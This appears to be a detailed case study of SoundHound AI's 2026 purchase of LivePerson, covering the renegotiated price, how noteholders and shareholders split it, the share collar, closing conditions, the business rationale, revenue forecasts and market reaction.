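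LivePerson's accounts for the same quarter looked better than this suggests. Revenue fell 12 percent from a year earlier, to $57.0 million, but the operating loss shrank from $16.9 million to $1.8 million, according to LivePerson's quarterly report. Cash rose by $6.5 million, to $101.5 million. However, a subscription company records revenue over the life of each contract, so lost customers can take time to show up in its results, according to Quartr's *LivePerson (LPSN) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). A customer that gave notice in March might keep paying for months. Because SoundHound was buying the revenue of later years, the notices were a better guide for it than the quarter's sales.

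LivePerson did not disclose how much revenue the departing customers had brought in, so it is impossible to tell whether a 12 percent cut was proportionate. SoundHound also had a strong bargaining position, since a failed sale would probably have deepened customers' doubts about LivePerson's finances. The first 30 days of exclusivity had ended, and LivePerson could have given notice and gone back to other parties. But the highest figure any of them had named was $200 million, $50 million less than SoundHound's reduced price. Houlihan Lokey, the investment bank the board hired to assess the price, valued the business at about $120 million to $255 million. SoundHound told LivePerson that the reduced price was its final offer, and the directors believed that further bargaining might end the deal.

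### How the noteholders took the loss

LivePerson's managers negotiated with the secured noteholders from April 15 to 18 over who would bear the $34 million reduction. The noteholders agreed to take all of it:

| $ million | March 9 | April 21 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynrock (first lien notes) | 200.0 | 178.0 | −22.0 |
| Second lien noteholders | 95.0 | 83.2 | −11.8 |
| Shareholders | 43.0 | 42.8 | −0.2 |
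| Holders of 2026 convertible notes | 20.1 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Minus required cash | −74.0 | −74.0 | 0 |
| Enterprise value | 284.1 | 250.1 | −34.0 |

The exact sums imply that Lynrock gave up $22.1 million, or 65 percent of the reduction, and the second lien noteholders gave up $11.9 million. The two groups then received $215,467 from the shareholders and split it equally. The table therefore shows a small loss for shareholders, and losses for the noteholders that are slightly smaller than the amounts they gave up.

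Taking the $34 million from the shareholders would have been difficult. It would have left them with $9 million, or about 70 cents a share, for stock then trading at around $3. Few would have had a reason to vote for the merger, and without their votes the noteholders would have lost the deal too.

In return, the noteholders set two conditions. The first capped the value of the shareholders' part at LivePerson's market value just before the announcement, with any excess going to the noteholders. In February, the noteholders had been willing to allow a premium of up to 20 percent.

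This condition cost the shareholders little, but only because LivePerson's stock had recently risen. At the closing price on April 20, their shares were worth $42,784,532.64, so only $215,467.36 of the planned $43 million went to the noteholders. At the average price over the previous 30 days, the shares would have been worth about $35 million, and the shareholders would have lost about $8 million. LivePerson emphasized that the deal paid 22 percent more than the 30-day average, but it paid no premium over the last price before the announcement.

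The second condition was that if LivePerson's cash at closing fell short of the target, only the shareholders would receive less. According to LivePerson's filing on the signed agreement, the shareholders' $42.8 million would fall by one dollar for each dollar missing from the $74 million target, although money LivePerson had used to retire its remaining convertible notes would not count as missing. A $10 million shortfall would have reduced the shareholders' payment by almost a quarter. If LivePerson had more cash than required, the noteholders would receive the extra.

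SoundHound's April 17 draft would have deducted any shortfall against the target from what the noteholders received. By April 20, its lawyers had shifted the deduction to the shareholders. LivePerson had ended March with $27 million more than the target, and its managers expected no shortfall even though some of its deal costs would count against that surplus.

SoundHound and LivePerson had been arguing since March over the fee LivePerson might owe if the sale failed. SoundHound first asked for 4 percent of LivePerson's enterprise value, or about $11 million, and LivePerson offered 4 percent of its equity value, less than $2 million. SoundHound also wanted LivePerson to pay if the noteholders' part of the deal fell through, even when LivePerson was not at fault. LivePerson objected, so SoundHound asked the noteholders to cover that case, but they refused to pay anything if the sale failed.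 The companies settled on $5 million plus SoundHound's expenses. LivePerson accepted that a noteholder's breach could make it owe a fee, and SoundHound agreed to limit the expenses it could claim in that case to $3.75 million.

Lawyers for SoundHound, LivePerson and the two groups of noteholders exchanged drafts into the early morning of April 21. LivePerson's board unanimously approved the agreements that morning, and the companies announced the sale before Nasdaq opened.

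## What was agreed on April 21, 2026

SoundHound and LivePerson signed two contracts that morning. In the merger agreement, SoundHound agreed to buy all of LivePerson's shares. In the notes restructuring agreement, the secured noteholders agreed to cancel LivePerson's debt to them in return for SoundHound stock. Each contract depended on the other. The announced price of $43 million came only from the merger agreement.

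### The division of the price

The $43 million, or exactly $42,784,532.64, was LivePerson's equity value. It paid for about 12.3 million shares that investors held and for roughly half a million more that employees and directors could still receive through stock awards and options. It paid off none of LivePerson's debt. For that, SoundHound promised the secured noteholders another $261.2 million of stock, six times as much. In a filing the same day, LivePerson gave each group's amount and the face value of the notes:

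| Group | Face value of notes | SoundHound stock | Stock per $100 of notes | Share of all the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynrock (first lien notes) | $221.9 million | $178.0 million | $80 | 59% |
| Second lien noteholders | $120.8 million | $83.2 million | $69 | 27% |
| Shareholders | None | $42.8 million | None | 14% |
| Total | $342.7 million | $304.0 million | | 100% |

Unpaid interest had added $5.8 million to the second lien notes since the end of 2025.

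SoundHound AI announced an enterprise value of $250 million, which is the $304 million of stock plus the $20.1 million needed to repay the remaining 2026 convertible notes, minus the $74 million in cash that LivePerson was to have before repaying them. The enterprise value is the same whether LivePerson repaid the notes before the sale or SoundHound did so afterward, since repaying them at face value reduces cash and debt by the same amount.

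According to the announcement, SoundHound also expected at least $100 million in revenue from LivePerson's customers in 2027. This figure is not the purchase price, and it differs from both the equity value and the enterprise value.

The secured noteholders gave up $81.5 million of face value. The concession was larger, at roughly $140 million, when measured against everything lenders could have demanded at closing. That total was about $350 million net of cash, according to LivePerson's proxy statement, *Schedule 14A* (2026). Under the deal, all the lenders together would receive about $207 million net of cash.

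The stock and the cash for the convertible notes came to $324.1 million. The table compares the agreed division with what each group would have received if the same sum had gone to creditors strictly by rank, counting only the face value of their notes:

| $ million | By rank | Under the deal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynrock (first lien notes) | 221.9 | 178.0 | −43.9 |
| Second lien noteholders | 102.2 | 83.2 | −19.0 |
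| Holders of 2026 convertible notes | 0 | 20.1 | +20.1 |
| Shareholders | 0 | 42.8 | +42.8 |

Lynrock had the first claim on LivePerson's assets, yet it provided about 70 percent of the money that went to the two groups with the lowest-ranking claims. That estimate probably overstates how much Lynrock gave up, because it assumes LivePerson would still have been worth $250 million in bankruptcy. No other potential buyer had mentioned more than $200 million, even without a bankruptcy.

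### The 22 percent premium

SoundHound AI measured the premium it announced against LivePerson's 30-day volume-weighted average price, which was about $2.73 a share. The deal price of $3.33 was the same as the closing price on April 20, because the noteholders had insisted on capping the shareholders' part at market value.

A 30-day average can be the fairer comparison when rumors of a sale have already pushed up the latest price. Otherwise, it shows only that the stock was recently cheaper. A shareholder who sold at the close on April 20 got $3.33 a share in cash, while one who kept the shares would get $3.33 worth of SoundHound stock months later, if the deal closed and SoundHound's price stayed within certain limits. The exchange was also taxable in the United States, so a shareholder with a gain could owe tax without receiving cash to pay it.

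### The share formula and the price collar

SoundHound's stock price was bound to change before closing. The companies therefore agreed on dollar amounts and left the number of shares open. For shareholders, the formula was:

SoundHound shares per LivePerson share = $42,784,532.64 ÷ number of LivePerson shares ÷ SoundHound's share price

The count of about 12.8 million LivePerson shares again included shares that employees and directors could still receive. Some employees' awards would become SoundHound awards instead of being paid out at closing. Warrants, including Lynrock's, would end without payment.

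The companies would set SoundHound's share price by averaging its daily volume-weighted average prices (VWAPs) over the ten consecutive trading days ending three trading days before closing. They also agreed on a price collar, under which they would use $7 if the average was below $7 and $12 if it was above $12.

An investor with 100 LivePerson shares was owed $333 of SoundHound stock under this formula. The table shows what she would receive at three SoundHound share prices, assuming the stock still traded at the average price on closing day. SoundHound would pay cash for any fraction of a share.

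| SoundHound's average price | Price used in the formula | SoundHound shares for 100 LivePerson shares | Value of those shares | Value of all stock paid to the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $7 | 47.6 | $238 | $217 million |
| $9 | $9 | 37.0 | $333 | $304 million |
| $14 | $12 | 27.8 | $389 | $355 million |

SoundHound's existing shareholders carried the price risk when its share price was between $7 and $12, because a lower price meant the company had to issue more new shares to deliver the same value, which diluted their stakes further. SoundHound would issue 25.3 million shares to all three groups combined at $12 and 43.4 million at $7.

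If SoundHound's stock fell below $7, the number of shares issued stopped rising, so the people receiving them bore any further loss. At $5, the investor with 100 LivePerson shares would get stock worth 29 percent less than $333. Above $12, the number of shares stopped falling, so she would gain from any further rise. The enterprise value of $250 million was therefore fixed only within the $7 to $12 collar. By the same arithmetic, it would be about $163 million with the stock at $5 and about $301 million at $14.

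SoundHound's stock closed at $8.32 on April 20. From that price, it had to fall 16 percent to reach the bottom of the collar or rise 44 percent to reach the top. In March, the companies had discussed limits of 25 percent in either direction, which would have run from $6.24 to $10.40 measured from the same price. Both changes favored SoundHound, because LivePerson's investors would start to bear losses after a smaller fall in the stock and start to gain only after a larger rise.

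Some risk remained even inside the collar, because the ten-day average could differ from the price on the day the shares arrived. If the average was $9 and the stock then dropped to $8.10, the investor's 37 shares would be worth about $300.

The secured noteholders' shares depended on the same average and collar. With SoundHound's stock at $5, Lynrock's shares would be worth $127 million, or 57 cents per dollar of face value, and the second lien noteholders would get 49 cents per dollar. If SoundHound paid the noteholders entirely in stock, the stock would have to reach about $15 for Lynrock to recover the full face value of its notes, and more than $17 for the second lien noteholders to recover theirs.

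The formula gave noteholders a possible reason to push SoundHound's price down. Inside the collar, a lower average price would bring them more shares, which they could sell at a profit if the price recovered. One way to do this is to sell the stock short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. In the notes restructuring agreement, the noteholders promised not to manipulate the price or build up new short positions larger than the number of SoundHound shares they held or expected to receive. They could still protect themselves against a fall in the price by selling borrowed shares in advance and replacing them with shares from the deal. SoundHound also had to make sure noteholders could resell their new shares as soon as the deal closed.

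### SoundHound's option to pay the noteholders in cash

Until two business days before closing, SoundHound could choose to replace some or all of the noteholders' stock with cash. It had to use the same proportion for every noteholder and base the cash on the fixed amounts of $178.0 million and $83.2 million.

The option to pay in cash was most valuable to SoundHound if its stock rose above $12. At $14, the noteholders' stock would be worth about $305 million, but SoundHound could settle the claims for $261.2 million in cash, and the noteholders would lose their gain from the higher price. The agreement therefore limited cash to half of the payment whenever the average stock price was above $12. At $14, paying half in cash would reduce the total to about $283 million and leave the noteholders with half of the gain.

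If the price fell below $7, SoundHound would save money by paying in stock. The noteholders had no right to demand cash, but SoundHound had to pay cash in place of any shares that would take a noteholder above 9.9 percent of its stock.

### The cash adjustment

Only the shareholders would bear a shortfall against the $74 million cash target. The target itself fell by the face value of any 2026 convertible notes that LivePerson retired after April 1. Suppose it retired all $20.1 million at face value. Its target would then be $53.9 million. If it had only $48.9 million left after deducting its deal costs, it would be $5 million short:

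| | On target | $5 million short |
|---|---|---|
| LivePerson's cash | $53.9 million | $48.9 million |
| Stock for Lynrock | $178.0 million | $178.0 million |
| Stock for second lien noteholders | $83.2 million | $83.2 million |
| Stock for shareholders | $42.8 million | $37.8 million |
| Value per LivePerson share | $3.33 | $2.94 |
| Enterprise value | $250.1 million | $250.1 million |

SoundHound would receive $5 million less cash but issue $5 million less stock, so its net price would not change. The $5 million is only 2 percent of the enterprise value, but LivePerson's shareholders would receive 12 percent less. With SoundHound's stock at $9, an investor with 100 LivePerson shares would get 32.7 SoundHound shares instead of 37.

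Shareholders had no matching chance of a gain. If LivePerson had $5 million more than its target, Lynrock would receive 65 percent of the surplus, or $3.25 million, and the second lien noteholders the other $1.75 million, both in cash. The second lien noteholders would also receive any savings from buying back convertible notes for less than face value, such as $1 million if LivePerson retired the $20.1 million of notes for $19.1 million. Lynrock would separately collect the interest that LivePerson still owed it in cash.

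LivePerson had to pay the noteholders' lawyers as well as its own advisers, and it had to deduct any unpaid fees from its cash before comparing that cash with the target. If cash was tight, shareholders could therefore end up paying the noteholders' legal bills. For a July closing, the merger agreement lowered the shareholders' target to $71 million, but the noteholders' surplus still depended on the $74 million figure.

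The companies would settle the cash figure before closing. LivePerson's finance chief had to certify an estimate 15 to 20 business days before closing, and SoundHound could then question it. The estimate that stood five business days before closing would become final.

### Conditions for closing

The merger needed approval from the holders of a majority of all outstanding LivePerson shares, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. SoundHound's shareholders did not need to vote.

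The companies also needed approvals under foreign investment laws, which allow governments to review purchases by foreign companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had to clear the registration document for the shares going to LivePerson's shareholders, and Nasdaq had to approve those shares for listing. A court order or law against the merger would block it. SoundHound could refuse to close if LivePerson had seriously broken its promises or suffered a "material adverse effect", the contract's term for severe damage to the business.

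The noteholders had to complete their exchange at the same time as the merger. SoundHound got the holders of all the secured notes to sign, so none could demand full repayment while the others accepted less. Before closing, they could sell their notes only to buyers who accepted the same terms, unless SoundHound agreed otherwise. Neither Lynrock nor the second lien noteholders had to close without the other, but if one of them refused to close, a Delaware court could order it to do so.

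Each noteholder also stated that it owned no more than 3 percent of LivePerson's shares. The second lien noteholders had received a large block of stock in the August 2025 exchange, and the noteholders were receiving most of SoundHound's payment, but no single noteholder had enough shares to control the vote.

Lynrock could end the notes restructuring agreement if LivePerson missed a payment on the first lien notes or let its cash fall below the $60 million those notes required. LivePerson and SoundHound would have at least 15 business days to fix the problem. The $60 million minimum could exceed the merger's cash target, which would fall to $53.9 million if LivePerson retired all its convertible notes. LivePerson could therefore have enough cash to avoid a price cut and still give Lynrock grounds to end the agreement.

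Once the deal closed, SoundHound, LivePerson and the noteholders would give up most legal claims against one another over LivePerson and its debt, including claims about the 2024 and 2025 exchanges, but not claims for fraud.

The companies had until October 21, 2026, to close the deal. If missing government approvals or a legal obstacle were all that prevented closing on that date, the deadline would move automatically to December 5, ten days before the convertible notes fell due. Any longer extension needed the consent of Lynrock and the holders of most of the second lien notes.

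### Termination and rival offers

Either company could end the merger agreement if the deadline passed or LivePerson's shareholders voted against the merger. SoundHound could also end it if LivePerson's board stopped recommending the deal or seriously violated its promise not to seek other buyers. LivePerson could end it to accept a better offer, but only before the shareholder vote. The notes restructuring agreement would end automatically if the merger agreement did. If the restructuring agreement ended first, SoundHound could cancel the merger.

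What LivePerson owed SoundHound depended on the reason for ending the deal:

| Reason | Payment by LivePerson |
|---|---|
| Its board withdrew its support, or it accepted a better offer | $5 million plus SoundHound's expenses |
| The noteholders' deal failed, unless SoundHound was mainly at fault | $5 million plus expenses of up to $3.75 million |
| Shareholders voted no, with the board still in favor and no rival offer | Nothing |

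If the noteholders' deal failed, LivePerson could thus owe as much as $8.75 million, about a fifth of what its shareholders were to receive.

The third row comes from the proxy statement, which describes the merger agreement after the companies amended it in July to pay for the Tel Aviv shares in cash. Shareholders who thought $3.33 was too low could reject the deal without LivePerson owing a termination fee, unless a rival had made an offer before the vote and LivePerson agreed to sell to any other buyer within the next 12 months.

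LivePerson could not look for other buyers after signing. If another buyer approached LivePerson with a serious written offer, the board could hold talks, but among other conditions it first had to find that the offer was better than SoundHound's or likely to become so. Before withdrawing its support for SoundHound's deal, the board had to give SoundHound five business days to improve its terms.

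The $5 million fee, about 39 cents per LivePerson share, was probably a smaller obstacle for a rival than the debt. The noteholders had promised not to discuss other deals and, unlike LivePerson's board, had no exception for better offers. A rival could negotiate with the board but could not ask Lynrock what discount it would accept until LivePerson had left the SoundHound deal. To avoid that uncertainty, the rival would have to plan on paying the noteholders everything they could demand, which meant an enterprise value about $100 million above SoundHound's price before shareholders received anything.

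## The business case and how it was received, spring 2026

SoundHound wanted LivePerson mainly for its customers. Large companies are slow to approve a software supplier, and then they usually start small and expand over years. SoundHound's chief executive, Keyvan Mohajer, told analysts on May 7 that buying a struggling company with long-standing customers saves much of that time. He added that SoundHound did not need to buy technology because it developed its own (SoundHound AI, *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

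SoundHound AI said the combined company would serve 25 of the Fortune 100 and 12 of the world's 15 largest banks. These counts don't show how much each customer spends or whether it is about to leave. SoundHound had to keep these customers and sell them more, and it gave several reasons to think it could.

### One conversation across phone and text

John Sabino, LivePerson's chief executive, said consumers expect to start a request by phone and finish it by text without repeating themselves. Many service departments can't offer this. In *SoundHound's LivePerson Deal Targets the Biggest Omnichannel CX Gap*, a report for the trade site CX Today, Wilkinson (2026) described how they run phone and digital service separately, with different suppliers and reports for each.

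Suppose the customer who wants to move her sofa delivery phones the shop, then boards a train and wants to finish by text. The software has to connect several things, and in spring 2026 SoundHound and LivePerson each had some of the parts:

| What to connect | What the software must do | Parts the companies already had |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Recognize that the caller and the person texting are the same customer | Amelia could verify callers; LivePerson could move callers on hold to messaging |
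| History | Carry over the order, the new date and anything already agreed | SoundHound transcribed calls; LivePerson stored message threads |
| Company systems | Look up and change the same delivery from either channel | Each company had its own connections to its own customers' systems |
| Handover to staff | Show an employee both the call and the messages | LivePerson had a screen for staff who answer messages |

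The single platform was still a plan on April 21. Two weeks later, SoundHound launched OASYS, its new system for building and running AI agents. OASYS uses a business's documents and existing software connections to build agents that can work by phone, text, web chat or kiosk, or in a car. It then looks for weaknesses in the agents' conversations and designs fixes, which a person has to approve. Mohajer said this reduced months of work to minutes.

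OASYS combined technology from Amelia, Interactions and SoundHound's other acquisitions, but not yet from LivePerson. Mohajer said it would "hopefully" include the best of LivePerson later. Some large customers were testing OASYS, but he wouldn't say how many would move to it or when. He said SoundHound had to move existing customers carefully because some of their connections contained thousands of adjustments made over years. LivePerson's customers, many of them with the company for over a decade, would probably need the same care.

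LivePerson had a second platform, Syntrix, which the companies listed beside the Conversational Cloud in their announcement. They didn't say what would happen to it after the merger.

The launch of OASYS also weakened part of the argument for the deal. If OASYS agents could already handle text and web chat, SoundHound didn't need LivePerson to enter those channels. LivePerson could still contribute its tools for human staff and its connections to customers' systems. Wilkinson thought the deal could increase the share of requests handled without staff and make staff more productive, provided the companies could turn their scale into measurable improvements.

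### Selling voice agents to LivePerson's customers

LivePerson's customers often asked for voice AI, and Mohajer said SoundHound could offer it to them immediately. His best evidence that large companies would pay for it was his claim that an unnamed Fortune 100 insurer saved more than $10 million a quarter in labor costs with SoundHound's software. The average large or mid-sized customer paid LivePerson $680,000 in all of 2025, so even a much smaller saving could justify buying a second product.

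SoundHound did not announce how many LivePerson customers had asked for voice AI, what they might pay or whether any had agreed to buy. Companies that answer phones already have suppliers for that work. Mohajer himself said that winning large customers takes time, so quick sales to LivePerson's customers are less likely even if SoundHound has the product ready.

SoundHound also expected to keep more of LivePerson's customers by removing their doubts about LivePerson's finances. Mohajer said the combination would address LivePerson's finances, outdated platform and slow product development, and that the story "just kind of gets fixed overnight." He was largely right about the debt, since closing the deal would cancel nearly all of it, but a new platform would take longer. Canceling the debt also would not end competition from companies with bigger budgets and more varied products, which LivePerson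 listed as a separate reason for selling.

SoundHound was also unprofitable. It had $216 million in cash and no debt at the end of March 2026, but its operations used $26.3 million that quarter. At that rate, the cash would last about two years. A bank choosing a supplier for five years could still have doubts about SoundHound, though fewer than about LivePerson.

Mohajer also pointed to SoundHound's record with acquisitions. He said its first, the restaurant-ordering company SYNQ3, had gone from decline to steady growth within two years, and its latest had beaten its revenue forecast for the first quarter of 2026. SoundHound gave no sales figures for either. It had paid $25 million for SYNQ3, while LivePerson had higher revenue than SoundHound itself in 2025, so success with SYNQ3 is weak evidence that SoundHound could turn LivePerson around.

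### A billion messages a month

LivePerson carried about a billion messages a month. SoundHound AI said that adding these to its own billions of yearly voice interactions would give it "tens of billions of customer interactions annually" and improve its models.

The total counts each message as an interaction, which makes the collection look larger than it is. A billion messages a month is 12 billion a year, or 1.2 billion conversations if the average conversation contains ten messages.

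The messages could still help train an AI agent to handle service requests, because a typed conversation between a customer and an employee shows how people phrase a problem, what the employee asks next and how the two resolve it. They are less useful for speech recognition, which requires voice recordings.

The bigger uncertainty is whether SoundHound could train its models on LivePerson's messages. Banks, airlines and shops use LivePerson to exchange these messages with their customers, and they can contain names, addresses and account details. Whether SoundHound could use one bank's messages to train a model for other companies would depend on the bank's contract and on privacy law. SoundHound and LivePerson presented the data as an advantage in their announcement without explaining what permission they had to use it. The billion messages a month are therefore an upper limit on the new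 training data. The usable amount could be much smaller, and it would shrink as customers left.

The data could help SoundHound develop its own AI models. Mohajer told analysts that the company would extend these models from speech recognition to language and speech synthesis, so that it would usually not need to pay for other companies' models to run OASYS. He expected this to cost less than 1 percent of SoundHound's market value in 2026, or roughly $33 million at most, and to save about ten times as much. The savings depended on moving the acquired companies' customers to OASYS, and he gave no timetable for that.

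### The revenue forecasts

SoundHound forecast 2027 revenue of at least $350 million to $400 million, including at least $100 million from LivePerson's customers. The table compares this forecast with the two companies' 2025 results and their separate forecasts for 2026. The 2027 figure for SoundHound alone is the combined forecast minus $100 million, the minimum forecast from LivePerson's customers.

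| $ million | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoundHound | 168.9 | 225–260 | 250–300 |
| LivePerson | 243.7 | 195–207 | 100 |
| Total | 412.6 | 420–467 | 350–400 |

Even the top of the 2027 revenue range is below the two companies' combined revenue in 2025. SoundHound would still report rapid growth, because its 2025 results did not include LivePerson.

Nearly all of the difference between SoundHound's 2027 forecast and the roughly $279 million that analysts had been expecting came from the acquisition. Without LivePerson's $100 million, the middle of SoundHound's range was $275 million, only 13 percent above the middle of its 2026 forecast. Some investors took the forecast for better news than it was, and MarketBeat's *SoundHound AI (NASDAQ:SOUN) Stock Price Down 5.6%* described the difference from analysts' expectations as a sign of stronger growth.

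The $100 million from LivePerson was a very cautious figure. It allowed for losing 59 percent of LivePerson's 2025 revenue within two years:

| LivePerson's revenue in 2027 | $ million | Fall from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection by LivePerson's managers, without a merger | 183 | 25% |
| If revenue kept falling 22 percent a year, as in 2024 and 2025 | 148 | 39% |
| SoundHound's minimum | 100 | 59% |

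If LivePerson met its own 2026 forecast, its revenue would have to fall by half in 2027 to reach $100 million. SoundHound had cut its price in April because LivePerson was losing customers, some of whom would still have been paying in 2026.

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, asked on the May 7 call whether SoundHound planned to let some of LivePerson's business go before growing the rest. Michael Zagorsek, SoundHound's chief operating officer, did not directly confirm this. He said that when the company set targets for an acquisition, it considered both cancellations and expected new sales, allowed for any marked decline, and aimed to exceed the resulting target. SoundHound had called the $100 million "growable", which suggests it counted only the customers it expected to keep and sell more to.

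SoundHound said the deal would speed up its path to profitability, but a low revenue target, though easier to meet, makes that harder to achieve. LivePerson's managers projected that in 2027 their business would roughly break even before depreciation, interest, taxes and stock pay, on revenue of $183 million. They expected to have $132 million left after the direct cost of providing the service, enough to cover about $130 million of spending on sales, development and administration. At the same margin, revenue of $100 million would leave $72 million for those costs. SoundHound would have to cut them by about $58 million, or 45 percent, to break even by the same measure.

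Some savings were likely, because a combined company doesn't need two sets of executives or two stock market listings. Mohajer said SoundHound had also cut spending on duplicate cloud providers and other suppliers after earlier acquisitions. But LivePerson had already reduced its staff by a third in 2025, and SoundHound was also promising its customers faster product development.

The companies also announced that combined revenue should reach $500 million from existing customers alone, through sales of voice AI to LivePerson's customers and of the joint product to SoundHound's. In the same announcement, they called the $500 million an "opportunity". Reaching it would require $100 million to $150 million more than the 2027 range. If all of that came from LivePerson customers who together spent $100 million, they would have to at least double their spending. Sales to SoundHound's customers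 would make the required increase smaller. The companies didn't give a date or say how much they expected from each group of customers, so investors could not check whether SoundHound was on track.

### The price compared with other companies

The deal gave LivePerson an enterprise value of $250 million, about equal to its 2025 revenue. That was 1.2 times the roughly $204 million in revenue that LivePerson's managers expected for 2026, and 2.5 times the $100 million that SoundHound expected for 2027.

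Houlihan Lokey, the bank that assessed the price for LivePerson's board, compared LivePerson with eight listed companies in communications and customer service software. Their enterprise values ranged from 0.74 to 1.95 times expected 2026 revenue, with a median of 1.10, according to LivePerson. SoundHound paid slightly more than the median for a company whose revenue was shrinking quickly, although the price was low for AI software.

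Buyers paid far more, relative to sales, for companies that were growing. In July 2025 NiCE, which makes contact center software, agreed to buy Cognigy, a developer of AI service agents, for $955 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *NiCE acquires customer service AI startup Cognigy for $955M* (2025). LivePerson's price equaled one year of its sales. At that ratio, Cognigy would have needed more than twice the combined 2025 revenue of SoundHound and LivePerson, and as a startup it almost certainly had far less. NiCE expected Cognigy's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, to grow 80 percent in 2026, while LivePerson expected its revenue to fall 15 to 20 percent.

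The difference in growth explains much of the difference in price. NiCE expected the sales it acquired to multiply, while SoundHound first had to stop losing the customers it acquired. Houlihan Lokey's eight-company comparison included NiCE itself, which investors valued at less than twice its expected revenue in April 2026, so a large, established customer base was evidently not enough to earn a high valuation in this market.

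On April 21, SoundHound's market value was $3.3 billion. After subtracting its cash, that was about 13 times its expected 2026 revenue, while LivePerson was priced at 1.2 times revenue. This made new stock an attractive way to pay for the acquisition. If LivePerson's customers bring in only $100 million, investors have to value the business at more than 2.5 times that revenue for the purchase to be worth what SoundHound paid. At LivePerson's own projection of $183 million, about 1.4 times would be enough.

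### Newer competitors

The Cognigy deal also made NiCE a stronger competitor to LivePerson. NiCE announced that Cognigy's agents worked in more than 100 languages and on any channel, and that Cognigy's customers included Mercedes-Benz, Nestlé and Lufthansa. NiCE could now sell these agents to contact centers that already used its other software, much as SoundHound hoped to sell its own agents to LivePerson's customers.

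An analyst asked Mohajer on May 7 about pressure from companies that make large language models. He said these companies sometimes ran trials with large businesses but that SoundHound rarely competed with them directly. In his view, large businesses want a partner to help work through their problems, while model companies mainly sell access to their software. He dismissed a group of newer companies as "LEGO makers" that assemble products from other companies' models. He said SoundHound's own speech recognition model, Polaris, was at least 35 percent more accurate than others in the company's tests.

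Accurate speech recognition is an advantage on the phone but matters much less in LivePerson's typed conversations, where newer companies can build agents on the same language models as everyone else. A bank with its own engineers can also build an agent on a general-purpose model without hiring SoundHound or a newer rival.

Faster ways of building agents could also make it easier for customers to leave. If competitors develop tools like OASYS, they can rebuild LivePerson's connections to its customers' systems more quickly. SoundHound would then have to rely more on quality and price to win renewals, because switching would be less trouble.

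### How analysts and investors reacted

Constellation Research described the purchase as "dumpster diving" for customers and revenue. It said SoundHound's business had momentum and that the deal could lead to similar purchases of "zombie software providers", companies with good customers but little growth. Mohajer later described the same strategy to analysts in milder terms.

The brokerage Wedbush was more positive. It kept its buy rating and 12-month price target of $12 for SoundHound stock and said the deal would prepare the company for a major change in the market, according to Miami Herald's *Wedbush is bullish on SoundHound AI, LivePerson merger*. Wedbush also emphasized the data, but it repeated SoundHound's phrase about tens of billions of interactions almost word for word, which adds little independent support. Other brokers' targets circulating that day, from $9 at Piper Sandler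 to $20 at HC Wainwright, were set before the announcement, so they were not judgments on the deal.

SoundHound's stock fell 5.6 percent on April 21, from $8.32 to $7.85, on about twice the usual trading volume. The Miami Herald article reported a rise of almost 5 percent to around $8, which does not match those prices. The reported rise may reflect a partial recovery, since the stock gained more than 3 percent before the market opened on April 22, according to Stocktwits' *SOUN Stock Rebounds After LivePerson Deal*.

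The wider market explains only part of the fall. The S&P 500 lost 0.65 percent that day, according to Yahoo Finance's *Stock Market Today, April 21*, and SoundHound's stock usually moved almost three times as much as the market, which would account for a drop of nearly 2 percent. Investors also had to consider dilution, because at $7.85 a share SoundHound would issue about 39 million new shares for LivePerson, increasing its total by roughly 9 percent. The day's fall reduced SoundHound's market value by about $200 million, compared with the deal's enterprise value of $250 million. One day's trading in such a volatile stock is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors doubted LivePerson was worth the price. By contrast, NiCE's stock had risen more than 4 percent when it announced its much more expensive purchase of Cognigy.

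SoundHound's fall to $7.85 did not reduce the $3.33 a share promised to LivePerson's investors, because the price was still inside the price collar.

### SoundHound's first-quarter results

On May 7 SoundHound AI (2026) reported its results for the first quarter, before LivePerson was part of the company:

| $ million, except gross margin | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
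| Revenue | 29.1 | 44.2 |
| Gross margin | 36.5% | 31.1% |
| Net profit or loss | 129.9 | −25.0 |
| Gain from revaluing shares promised to sellers | 176.1 | 39.4 |
| Net loss without that gain | −46.2 | −64.4 |
| Cash used in running the business | 19.2 | 26.3 |

SoundHound's revenue grew 52 percent, slightly more than analysts had expected. Some of the growth came from Interactions, a company SoundHound had not yet bought in early 2025. Excluding acquisitions, sales to makers of cars and other devices rose 88 percent. SoundHound did not give a similar figure for its call center business, which LivePerson would join, so the results don't show whether that business was growing without acquisitions.

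A $39 million gain from revaluing shares promised to sellers again reduced SoundHound's reported net loss. The company's finance chief, James Hom, called the revaluation an expense on the call, but the accounts show it as a gain. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, fell partly because of extra charges from a supplier, which Hom said would not recur.

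SoundHound kept its 2026 revenue forecast of $225 million to $260 million, which would require an average of $60 million to $72 million in each remaining quarter. Revenue was $44.2 million in the first quarter and $55.1 million in the last quarter of 2025. Hom said sales usually rose during the year because of seasonal demand and the timing of large contracts. Zacks' *SOUN Q1 Earnings Miss on Higher Costs, Revenue Beat, Stock Down* (2026) reported that the stock fell about 12 percent in after-hours trading. The loss per share was larger than analysts had expected, which the article attributed to higher costs, including those from acquisitions.

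## From signing to closing, April to September 2026

SoundHound and LivePerson took four and a half months to close the deal. An Israeli securities rule and low turnout among LivePerson's shareholders delayed it more than foreign governments did. The companies applied in May for foreign investment approval in five countries, and by July 1 Canada, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom had given it, according to LivePerson. Only Bulgaria's approval was outstanding when LivePerson sent shareholders its proxy statement on July 9.

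### The Israeli prospectus requirement

LivePerson's shares traded on Nasdaq and in Tel Aviv, but SoundHound's did not trade in Tel Aviv. In April the companies had agreed to pay every LivePerson shareholder in SoundHound stock. They worked out only after signing that Israeli law would require SoundHound to file an Israeli prospectus before issuing stock to holders in Tel Aviv. Preparing one could have delayed the vote by months.

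During May the companies' lawyers hoped to avoid the requirement by getting a no-action letter, in which the Israel Securities Authority would state that SoundHound did not need to file. They concluded that they would not get one because too many LivePerson shares traded in Tel Aviv. Delisting the stock there would have improved their chances, but it would have taken 90 days, and LivePerson could not have called its shareholder meeting until the delisting took effect and the letter arrived.

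LivePerson gave notice on June 7 anyway, which put the delisting at around September 9. If shareholders had then received the six weeks' notice they eventually got, the vote would have been around October 21, the original deadline for closing the deal.

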